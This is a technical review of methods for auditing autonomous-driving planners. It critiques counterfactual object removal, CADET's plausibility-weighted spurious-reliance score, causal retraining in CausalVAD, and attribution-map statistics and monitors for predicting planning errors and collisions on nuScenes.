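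Even if erasing an object reliably brings the planned trajectory closer to the human path, the planner may have been right to respond to that object. In one scene, erasing one car brought the best trajectory 2.49 metres closer to the human path, and erasing another brought it 1.90 metres closer. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model relied on these cars too much. But if the human driver passed them quickly while the model planned to slow down, erasing them would improve the match even though slowing down was sensible. Separating justified from spurious reliance therefore requires a standard other than distance from the human path.

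### Objects that hide each other's effect

Removing one object at a time, like blanking one camera at a time, misses causes that can replace each other. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two other cars approach. If either one disappears, the other still blocks the turn, so both would appear irrelevant in a removal test.

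An alternative is to start from an empty road and add one object at a time. When two cars are approaching, either one alone makes the planner wait, so both count as relevant. In tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system, adding one such car moved the planned trajectory by an average of 6.1 metres over five seconds, while adding a car that stopped to give way moved it by 0 metres.

Adding objects has the opposite weakness. Like sufficiency, it misses objects that matter only together, such as a slow lorry ahead and a car in the next lane that blocks overtaking. Using both tests therefore makes sense. For a camera planner, however, the experimenter would have to generate an otherwise empty street and paint each object into it, which is harder than erasing one object.

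The same problem affects group removals. *CausalAgents* (2022) is a benchmark for models that predict how road users will move. People label the road users that affect the car, and the test removes some or all of the others, on the assumption that a robust model's predictions should not change. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that this assumption can fail because the labels apply to single road users. Removing two cars that each seem irrelevant may have an effect, as at the T-junction, and a model's prediction should then change.

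### Causal confusion, and why influence cannot detect it

A planner that learns by imitation can come to rely on a cue that accompanies the driver's action but doesn't cause it, a problem called causal confusion. Guo and colleagues cite a well-known example from a 2019 paper by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, in which a dashboard indicator lights up when a human driver brakes. A network that copies the driver can learn to brake when the indicator is on, because this predicts most of the recorded braking. But when the network drives, the indicator comes on only after it brakes, so it may fail to brake for a new hazard.

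Scenery can mislead a planner in the same way. Suppose a mailbox stands where the recorded drivers often slowed down, and the planner has learned to slow down for mailboxes. Removing a mailbox moves its plan by 3 metres, and so does removing a slow car ahead. A better mask, a finer search or more random seeds would only make the 3-metre measurement more precise. We can't tell from the planner's output that one response is sensible and the other is a mistake, because that depends on how cars and mailboxes affect traffic.

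Comparing the planner's responses across conditions can reveal spurious reliance only if the coincidence behind it is absent in some of those conditions. A response to mailboxes that appears only in sunny scenes would look suspicious. But if recorded drivers slowed near mailboxes in every kind of weather, the planner's response to mailboxes would be as consistent as its response to cars.

### CADET's score

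CADET, the method by Guo and colleagues, adds a rule about which objects could physically affect the car. It works on the planner's internal list of detected road users, called agents, and not on pixels. For each agent i, it replaces the agent's feature vector with a neutral one, reruns the planning step and measures how far the plan moves:

rᵢ = ‖plan with every agent − plan without agent i‖₂

Dividing by the largest value in the frame gives an influence between 0 and 1:

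Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ

The physical plausibility of the agent is

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ

where cᵢ is the detector's confidence that the agent exists, πᵢ is how much the agent's current and predicted positions overlap with the car's driving corridor, and τᵢ is urgency, which rises as the time to a collision gets shorter. The weight ωᵢ depends on the type of agent and is higher for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians.

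The combined score is high when an agent has a strong influence but low plausibility:

scoreᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ)

Here σᵢ measures how much the influence varies between conditions such as rain and night, and λ is its weight. Calculating σᵢ requires repeated measurements in different conditions, which a single frame can't provide, so in practice the score is I(1 − ρ). CADET flags an agent as spurious if its score exceeds 0.5. A car ahead with an influence of 1 and a plausibility of 0.8 scores 0.2, so CADET does not flag it. A car parked well off the road with an influence of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.05 scores 0.67, so CADET flags it.

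As a safeguard, CADET also sets the score to zero for any agent with a plausibility of 0.6 or more. Without the σ term, this changes nothing, because influence is at most 1 and such an agent can't score above 0.4 anyway. Moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 hardly affected accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to real hazards having high plausibility, but the limit on these agents' scores probably explains part of it.

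Scaling by the frame's maximum causes a more serious problem. As in a normalised map, an agent that moves the plan by only 2 centimetres can look decisive. In another frame, a parked car that moves the plan by a metre may go unflagged because the car ahead moves it by 3 metres. Reporting the unscaled shift next to each flag would fix this.

### Synthetic scenes with planted shortcuts

Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on 400 synthetic scenes with a mock planner made of simple driving rules. This planner brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine.

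| Object | Role | Average influence | Average plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | Real hazard | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Pedestrian | Real hazard | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Tree | No effect | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | Shortcut in all weather | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Billboard | Shortcut in sunshine | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Mailboxes had more influence than vehicles or pedestrians, so no influence threshold could flag the mailboxes without also flagging the real hazards. Plausibility alone couldn't distinguish mailboxes from trees, which don't influence the planner.

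Guo and colleagues compared four ways of flagging spurious objects. Precision is the fraction of flagged objects that were spurious, and recall is the fraction of spurious objects that were flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Plausibility alone | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Consistency between conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 |

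There were about 265 spurious objects among 1,790. Influence alone therefore produced roughly 470 false alarms, compared with about 12 for the combined score.

This test shows clearly why the extra information helps, but it's weak evidence about real planners. The researchers wrote the mock planner and planted shortcuts that fit the method, mostly static objects beside the road, which CADET's plausibility rule gives low values. The high precision shows that the score works when the rule is right, but not whether the rule is right on real streets. Accuracy also depended on how strongly the mock planner used the shortcuts. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92 in the main test but 0.61 for a version with weak shortcuts.

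Guo and colleagues noticed that one of their own tests would be circular. The test was meant to check whether suppressing the flagged objects made the plan more stable when irrelevant objects disappeared. If the plausibility rule also chose which objects disappeared, a method that had already suppressed all of them would automatically get a perfect score. They therefore added new irrelevant objects instead. On this fairer test, suppressing the flagged objects raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Suppressing everything implausible raised it to 0.99 but removed 67 per cent of all objects, compared with 13 per cent for the combined score.

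### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues audited a real planner, SparseDrive, on 81 nuScenes frames containing 4,016 detected agents. They counted an agent as relevant if its plausibility was at least 0.6 and as irrelevant if it was below 0.2. Removing a relevant agent changed the plan by an average of 0.046 relative to the plan's size, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The ratio of the two unrounded averages was 9.5.

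That average could hide a planner's reliance on many irrelevant agents that each have a small effect. Guo and colleagues report 64 relevant agents and more than 3,100 irrelevant ones. If the individual effects simply added up, the irrelevant agents together would have about five times as much influence as the relevant ones. This is only a rough calculation, because effects don't add up so neatly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that CADET can miss shortcuts spread thinly over many agents.

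They also found that the strongest irrelevant agent in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as an average relevant agent. This comparison is uneven because it sets the largest of about 40 values against an average. If the influence of irrelevant agents followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.005, the largest of 40 would average about 0.021 by selection alone. The measured value is more than twice that, so some irrelevant agents probably have unusually strong effects. A fairer comparison would use the strongest relevant agent in the same frame, but some frames have none, since there are only 64 relevant agents in 81 frames.

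Selection also undermines another of their results. The flagged agents had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the relevant ones, which Guo and colleagues call a direct sign of causal confusion. But an agent can be flagged only if its influence exceeds half of the frame's maximum. No such threshold applied to the relevant agents, so we should expect the flagged ones to have a higher average.

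The audit covers only one route from an agent to the plan. It sets the agent's feature vector to zero after the network has processed the images, so the agent can still affect the plan through other features, such as the front-image average that SparseDrive uses to represent its own car. The researchers also emptied the planner's memory before every frame. The planner's average error in this set-up was 0.89 metres, whereas *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.61 metres for SparseDrive on the full validation set. The choice of frames may explain some of the difference.

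Suppressing the flagged agents raised the error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0.00 to 0.08 per cent. With so few frames, a single collision could account for the change in collision rate. Guo and colleagues argue that the small rise in error shows how insensitive displacement error is to what a planner relies on, which may be true because open-loop error depends so heavily on ego status. But the error rose at all three horizons, by 15 per cent at one second, and it's just as possible that some flagged agents gave the planner useful information. The stability score improved only from 0.887 to 0.896, and Guo and colleagues point out that they had to use the circular version of the test on real frames.

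### What the plausibility rule dismisses

CADET can flag sensible caution as a fault. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting to cross at the kerb, 4 metres to the side of the car's path. In the synthetic test, every object more than 3.5 metres to the side had a plausibility of zero. If the planner slows for her and no other object in the frame influences the plan more, she gets a score of 1, the highest possible without the σ term. Suppressing her would make the planner drive on as if she weren't there.

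*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) handles this case better by sorting objects into three categories. An object is active if the car would have behaved differently without it during the previous two seconds. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could gain one within half a second through a single physically possible change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crosswalk. Any other object, such as a van parked out of the way, is a distractor. An audit using these categories could flag reliance on distractors and treat slowing for a dormant pedestrian as caution.

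These labels take much more work than a formula. A language model drafted a description of each scene, and people had to correct 46 per cent of the 3,189 drafts. Human judgement also varies. In *CausalAgents*, five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them chose it. For 24 per cent of those road users, only one person had done so. People can also disagree with a planner. Lusvarghi and colleagues found that the Autoware planner produced the same trajectory with and without a car that stops to give way, but human annotators had labelled such a car as important.

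CADET's rule can treat even a vehicle directly in the car's path as a spurious influence, because it multiplies plausibility by the detector's confidence. A half-hidden car in the lane, detected with a confidence of 0.4, gets a plausibility of 0.4 if its class weight is 1. If it is also the most influential agent in the frame, its score is 0.6 and CADET flags it. Guo and colleagues write that the method never suppresses a physically plausible agent, but this holds only if low confidence counts as low plausibility. Removing confidence from the rule would fix this case, but it would also keep CADET from flagging false detections in the lane.

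The audit also can't flag anything the detector doesn't report as an agent, such as building facades, one of the paper's examples of a misleading cue. A region map could cover facades because it scores every part of the image. An engineer could look for high-scoring regions that contain no road users, lane markings or signals. If one is on a facade, the engineer could erase the whole facade and check whether the plan changes.

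### Retraining instead of auditing

Tang and colleagues try to prevent causal confusion during training. Their example is a planner that learns to slow down at every intersection because cars ahead often brake there. It might slow down at an empty intersection, or react too late when a car brakes somewhere else.

They use a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) · P(z)

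S is the scene feature of interest, Y is the driving decision, and z is the context. The expression do(S) means setting S deliberately instead of observing it. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs with S.

Suppose that the car ahead brakes in one moment out of ten, and that intersections account for 20 per cent of all moments but 80 per cent of those when it brakes. At intersections, the human driver slows down 90 per cent of the time if the car ahead brakes and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Elsewhere, the figures are 50 and 10 per cent. In the raw data, the driver slows in 82 per cent of the moments when the car ahead brakes and 17 per cent of the moments when it doesn't, so its braking appears to raise the chance of slowing by 65 percentage points. If intersections are given their overall weight of 20 per cent in both cases, the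 figures become 58 and 20 per cent, and the difference falls to 38 points. The rest of the apparent effect arises because the car ahead brakes more often at intersections, where the driver is more likely to slow anyway.

The planner's training data has no labels for context, so Tang and colleagues approximate it. They run a trained VAD over the data and cluster the model's internal features into 10 typical contexts for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for road users. New modules estimate which part of a feature only reflects its context and subtract that part. The researchers then train the whole network from scratch.

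The new planner had a lower average error on nuScenes than the small version of VAD it builds on (0.54 metres versus 0.74). It also had a lower collision rate (0.11 per cent versus 0.44) and a lower error in turns (0.69 metres versus 1.07). However, lower error alone doesn't show that the planner stopped relying on shortcuts.

Setting the speed input to zero is a more direct test. It raised the small VAD's error to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's to 4.80. CausalVAD is less sensitive to the false speed, but its error still grew almost ninefold. Some dependence on speed is justified, so this test can't separate spurious from justified reliance either.

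Retraining also produces a different planner, so it doesn't help an engineer investigate one already on the road. A removal test could still measure whether retraining eliminates a particular shortcut. An experimenter could add mailboxes to the training images wherever the human driver slowed down, train both VAD and CausalVAD on them, and compare how far each plan moves when a mailbox is removed. Tang and colleagues don't report such a test.

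## Using the shape of a map to predict planning errors

Yang and colleagues ask whether the spread of attribution over the six images is enough to predict a bad plan, without any outside judgement about which objects matter.

The hypothesis is that a plan based on little visual evidence is more fragile. If one small region has most of the attribution, a raindrop or a passing van that hides it could change the whole trajectory. If many regions share the attribution, the planner might still output much the same trajectory when one of them is hidden. The second prediction is less certain because some regions matter only together, like the give-way sign and the cyclist, and hiding either one changes the plan.

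### Entropy and spatial variance

Yang and colleagues normalise each map so that its scores add up to 1, then reduce it to three numbers: attribution entropy, within-camera spatial variance and the Gini coefficient of the camera shares.

Attribution entropy measures how evenly the attribution is spread over the pixels:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is one pixel's fraction of the total and the sum runs over every pixel of every camera. For an image of only four pixels with a quarter of the attribution each, H is log 4, or 1.39 using natural logarithms. If one pixel has 85 per cent and the others have 5 per cent each, H falls to 0.59. Raising e to the power of H gives an effective number of pixels, which is 4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

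At BridgeAD's image size, attribution spread evenly over all six images has an entropy H of 13.9, and attribution confined to a single region of 1,800 pixels has an entropy of 7.5. The balance between cameras can change H by at most log 6, or 1.8, so H mostly reflects the spread of attribution within the images.

Entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. Two small patches with equal attribution give the same H whether they are side by side or at opposite edges of the image. Spatial variance covers this. For each camera, it is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre, and the final value averages the cameras by their shares:

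σ² = Σ_c share_c · (average squared distance from the centre in camera c)

Suppose the front camera has 80 per cent of the attribution, in two equal patches 100 pixels apart. Each patch is 50 pixels from their midpoint, so the variance is 2,500. The front-left camera has the other 20 per cent, in two equal patches 400 pixels apart, which gives a variance of 40,000. The average variance, weighted by each camera's share of the attribution, is 0.8 × 2,500 + 0.2 × 40,000 = 10,000. This ignores the size of the patches.

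The hypothesis predicts more risk with lower entropy, lower spatial variance and a higher Gini coefficient. These three measures were only weakly correlated. On each planner, the rank correlation between any two of them was at most 0.12 in absolute value.

### Results on three planners

Yang and colleagues ran BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD on the nuScenes validation set with the released weights unchanged. They measured risk by ADE and by collisions, counting a collision when the car's outline, moved along the planned trajectory, overlaps an obstacle's recorded position at any waypoint. They used the three statistics to predict ADE with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients, and collisions with logistic regression.

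AUROC is the probability that a random moment with a collision gets a higher score than a random moment without one. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with ADE, then the AUROC for collisions.

| Predictor | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.285 / 0.721 | 0.219 / 0.691 | 0.035 / 0.606 |
| Spatial variance | 0.093 / 0.615 | 0.197 / 0.678 | 0.298 / 0.718 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.144 / 0.647 | 0.128 / 0.628 | 0.048 / 0.602 |
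| All three statistics | 0.310 / 0.768 | 0.299 / 0.770 | 0.307 / 0.765 |
| Three layout controls | 0.137 / 0.611 | 0.034 / 0.552 | 0.231 / 0.635 |
| Layout controls and statistics | 0.369 / 0.792 | 0.308 / 0.773 | 0.350 / 0.795 |
| Ten further scene controls | 0.071 / 0.702 | 0.405 / 0.689 | 0.025 / 0.477 |
| Ten controls and statistics | 0.332 / 0.802 | 0.478 / 0.794 | 0.309 / 0.772 |

The combined statistics predict errors about equally well on all three planners. They clearly contain some information about risk, but not much about ADE. A rank correlation of 0.3 means they account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the ranking of errors.

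The result also holds on held-out scenes. Yang and colleagues fitted the models on 80 per cent of the scenes, tested them on the rest and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The rank correlations were 0.298, 0.322 and 0.343 for BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, and the AUROCs were 0.763, 0.782 and 0.779. This is unsurprising, because a model with three inputs has little room to overfit 120 scenes. The held-out scenes also come from the same dataset, so the test does not cover another car, camera layout or country.

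In a more practical test, they flagged the 10 per cent of held-out moments with the highest predicted error and measured what share of the 10 per cent with the highest actual error this caught. Recall was 0.42 for BridgeAD and 0.40 for the other two, compared with 0.10 for random flagging. With about 1,200 held-out moments, an engineer would review 120 and find about 50 of the 120 worst, missing about 70. About 70 of the flags would be false alarms. Flagging 20 per cent raised recall to between 0.61 and 0.64.

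The highest scores were not always the most reliable. For BridgeAD, the top 60 moments in such a set would contain about 20 of the worst plans, and the next 60 would contain about 30. But the interval for the top 60 is very wide, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What the controls and the RISE maps rule out

If crowded streets produce both distinctive maps and large errors, counting objects would predict risk as well as the map does. To test this, Yang and colleagues built three layout controls from the nuScenes annotations, one to match each attribution statistic: the number of visible objects, how widely they are spread within each image, and how unevenly they are divided among the cameras. These controls predicted collisions much worse than the attribution statistics did, and adding them to the statistics improved the predictions only slightly, so object layout, at least as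 measured by these controls, does not explain the result.

The ten further controls include the number of objects within 5 metres, the number of approaching vehicles and the car's own speed. On UniAD, they predicted ADE better than the attribution statistics did, almost entirely because of speed. Combining the two sets predicted ADE better than either set alone, so the map adds information that speed does not provide.

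The results for BridgeAD and GenAD are harder to trust, because a model fitted and tested on the same moments should normally do about as well as its best single input. For GenAD's collisions, the ten controls together gave an AUROC of 0.477, which is worse than guessing, while speed alone gave 0.648. For BridgeAD's ADE, the ten together reached 0.071, while the average number of radar returns per object alone reached 0.155. Missing values or poorly scaled inputs might be the cause. Until someone explains these figures, the fair comparison is with the best single control. Attribution still predicts errors better than that control on these two planners, but by a smaller margin than the joint models suggest.

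None of the controls describes the manoeuvre. Planners tend to make larger errors in turns (VAD's was about 45 per cent higher there than overall), and the evidence for a turn may well be spread differently over the images. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out the planned trajectory's length and curvature, which they consider too close to the errors they want to predict. But the planner's output already gives both, without a map or a recorded human path. If they predict errors as well as the map's shape does, there is no reason to compute a map for this purpose.

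The controls also omit D, which normalising removes from the map. When D is tiny, small, scattered effects may raise the entropy, so entropy could partly be a proxy for how much the planner uses its cameras at all. Adding D as a control would test this.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the analysis with maps from RISE. The AUROC for collisions fell to 0.642 for BridgeAD, 0.651 for UniAD and 0.728 for GenAD, and the rank correlations with ADE fell to 0.205, 0.226 and 0.292, in the same order. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the two-stage search. It could still depend on the masking, because both methods use the same regions and the same filler. Repeating the test with blurred regions would help show whether it does.

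On GenAD, spatial variance had the highest AUROC with the original maps, but the Gini coefficient had the highest with RISE maps (0.682). On UniAD, both statistics were close to chance with RISE maps, at 0.512 and 0.516. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between planners to their architectures, but the RISE results suggest that the attribution method also affects which statistic best predicts planning errors.

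### Does the direction match the hypothesis?

The table doesn't show whether concentrated attribution goes with higher or lower risk, because Yang and colleagues aligned the signs so that larger values always mean higher risk. If GenAD's errors were larger when its attribution was more spread out, the raw correlation would contradict the hypothesis, but the table would still show 0.298.

The paper does not publish the raw signs. Its hypothesis treats low spatial variance as the danger sign, but its discussion of impact lists "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that occur together with higher risk. On at least one planner, then, the direction may be the reverse of what was predicted. This matters most for GenAD, where variance is the leading statistic and entropy contributes little. The paper also reports that each statistic kept its direction with RISE maps, but not what that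 direction was. Publishing nine signs, one for each statistic on each planner, would answer the question.

The opposite relationship is also plausible. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) is based on the idea that a driving network concentrates on the lane markings when it drives well, and that its attention scatters into the background before a failure. A regression can use either pattern because it learns the sign from the data. But the explanation that a planner fails because it relies on too little evidence requires errors to increase as the map becomes more concentrated.

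Even a correlation with the expected sign would not show that concentrated reliance causes errors. At a junction, for example, a planner may rely mostly on one traffic light and also mispredict how fast the human driver will pull away. The junction would then explain both the low entropy and the large error.

Neither measure of risk tests fragility directly, because both use plans made from clean images. A more direct test would be to pair moments with similar scenes and plans but different entropy, add the same rain or dirt to the images, and compare how much the errors grow. Yang and colleagues report no such test.

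The collision measure comes from open-loop evaluation, so a predicted collision might never happen in real traffic, where another driver could brake or the planner could correct its plan half a second later. Yang and colleagues also don't report the number of collisions. BridgeAD's usual collision rate corresponds to only about five moments, for which a standard approximation puts the half-width of the 95 per cent interval for the AUROC at about 0.24. Yang and colleagues report a half-width of 0.036, which would require at least 230 collisions. Their broader definition, which covers any obstacle at any waypoint, may include that many, but most of the collisions they predict would then be events that the usual rate leaves out.

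### Earlier monitors based on maps

Researchers were using attribution maps to predict failures well before six-camera planners. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict a steering network's error. The second network did better with attribution maps than with the camera images.

ThirdEye monitors a lane-keeping network that receives one front-facing image and outputs a steering angle. ThirdEye's "attention maps" are gradient maps averaged over noisy copies of the image. Stocco and colleagues turned each map into a score in one of three ways: its average brightness, the change in that brightness since the previous map, or the error of a network trained to reconstruct maps from normal driving. ThirdEye raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set on normal driving.

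Yang and colleagues describe ThirdEye as using the entropy of attention maps, but none of its scores is an entropy. Only the third score depends on the shape of the map. The other two use average brightness, which can be the same for one bright spot and many dim ones. The second score, as the paper's formula defines it, is the difference between two averages, so it is zero when a bright spot jumps from one side of the road to the other. ThirdEye's results therefore provide little evidence about whether concentrated or scattered maps are riskier.

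Stocco and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on 349 failures, caused by bad weather, darkness or deliberately flawed networks. The version based on changes in brightness predicted 99 per cent of them on average, up to three seconds ahead, but only 44 per cent of its warnings were correct. Its F₃ score, which combines the two figures and gives more weight to catching failures, was 85 out of 100. SelfOracle, which flags unfamiliar camera images, scored 57.

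That lead disappeared in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which used the same sets of simulations to compare both monitors with two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starts and measures how much their outputs disagree. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

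| Monitor | F₃ score |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 5 to 50 networks | 90 to 94 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73 to 76 |
| SelfOracle | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 |

ThirdEye's score fell from 85 to 66, and SelfOracle's rose from 57 to 75. Grewal and colleagues counted 265 failures instead of 349, matched the warning windows to each recording's frame rate and chose the best alarm threshold for each method. Changes like these were apparently enough to reverse the order of the two older monitors. The ensembles also used retrained driving networks, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Still, the ensembles scored much higher, and ThirdEye took about 105 times as long as they did per image.

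### Cheaper signals for six-camera planners

The advantage of ensembles in lane keeping doesn't fully carry over to planners. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues tested several collision predictors on frozen planners, including UniAD and GenAD, using the same validation scenes as Yang and colleagues.

Their simplest predictor is a rule that checks whether any path the planner predicts for another road user comes too close to the plan. They also trained two versions of a small network, RiskMonitor. One uses only the planner's internal features, and the other adds the predicted positions of road users relative to the plan.

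| Collision predictor | AUROC, UniAD | AUROC, GenAD |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.640 | not tested |
| Rule on predicted paths | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Deep ensemble with the same rule | 0.815 | not tested |
| RiskMonitor, features only | 0.824 | 0.873 |
| RiskMonitor, features and positions | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Attribution statistics (other collision label) | 0.770 | 0.765 |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Xiong and colleagues count a plan as a collision if it comes within 1 metre of a road user, which happens in about 8 per cent of moments. They also score UniAD's plan before the final optimiser adjusts it. They trained RiskMonitor on all 700 training scenes, while the attribution models have only three inputs.

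With that caution, the attribution statistics seem to predict collisions better than a plain measure of uncertainty, about as well as the simple rule, and clearly worse than a trained monitor. The rule adds almost no computation to the planner's normal run, whereas computing one attribution map takes minutes, so the map is hard to justify if its only purpose is to predict collisions.

The shape of the map might still add information to the other signals. Between 11 and 21 per cent of the collisions in this study involved an object that the planner had not detected, and a rule based on predicted paths can't account for a road user who is missing from the predictions. Attribution statistics don't depend on the list of detected objects. A useful experiment would give one model the rule's output, the length and curvature of the plan, and the three attribution statistics, then check whether removing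 the statistics makes its predictions worse. Neither group reports this comparison.

### What an AUROC of 0.77 means for safety

Yang and colleagues warn that an AUROC of about 0.77 doesn't imply that a planner is safe to deploy. The remaining 0.23 is the fraction of pairs in which the moment with the collision gets the lower score, not an acceptable level of risk. A planner that collides in half of all moments and one that collides in one moment out of a thousand could both have an AUROC of 0.77.

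RiskMonitor's better version has a much higher AUROC but still misses many collisions. Xiong and colleagues grouped consecutive moments into episodes, so that one dangerous situation counted once. The monitor caught 34 to 54 per cent of the collision episodes, depending on the planner, when they allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 per cent when they allowed one every 30 seconds.

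In the NeuroNCAP simulator, braking whenever this monitor raised an alarm cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for the simple rule. All of these scenarios are dangerous by design, so the test can't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that their monitor is ready for the road.

Yang and colleagues suggest the more modest use of attribution statistics to pick out recorded scenes for engineers to examine before a planner is deployed. A low score does not rule out a planning error in a scene, because three numbers leave out most of what a map contains, and the statistical relationship is a poor guide to any single moment. They recommend running independent closed-loop tests as well.
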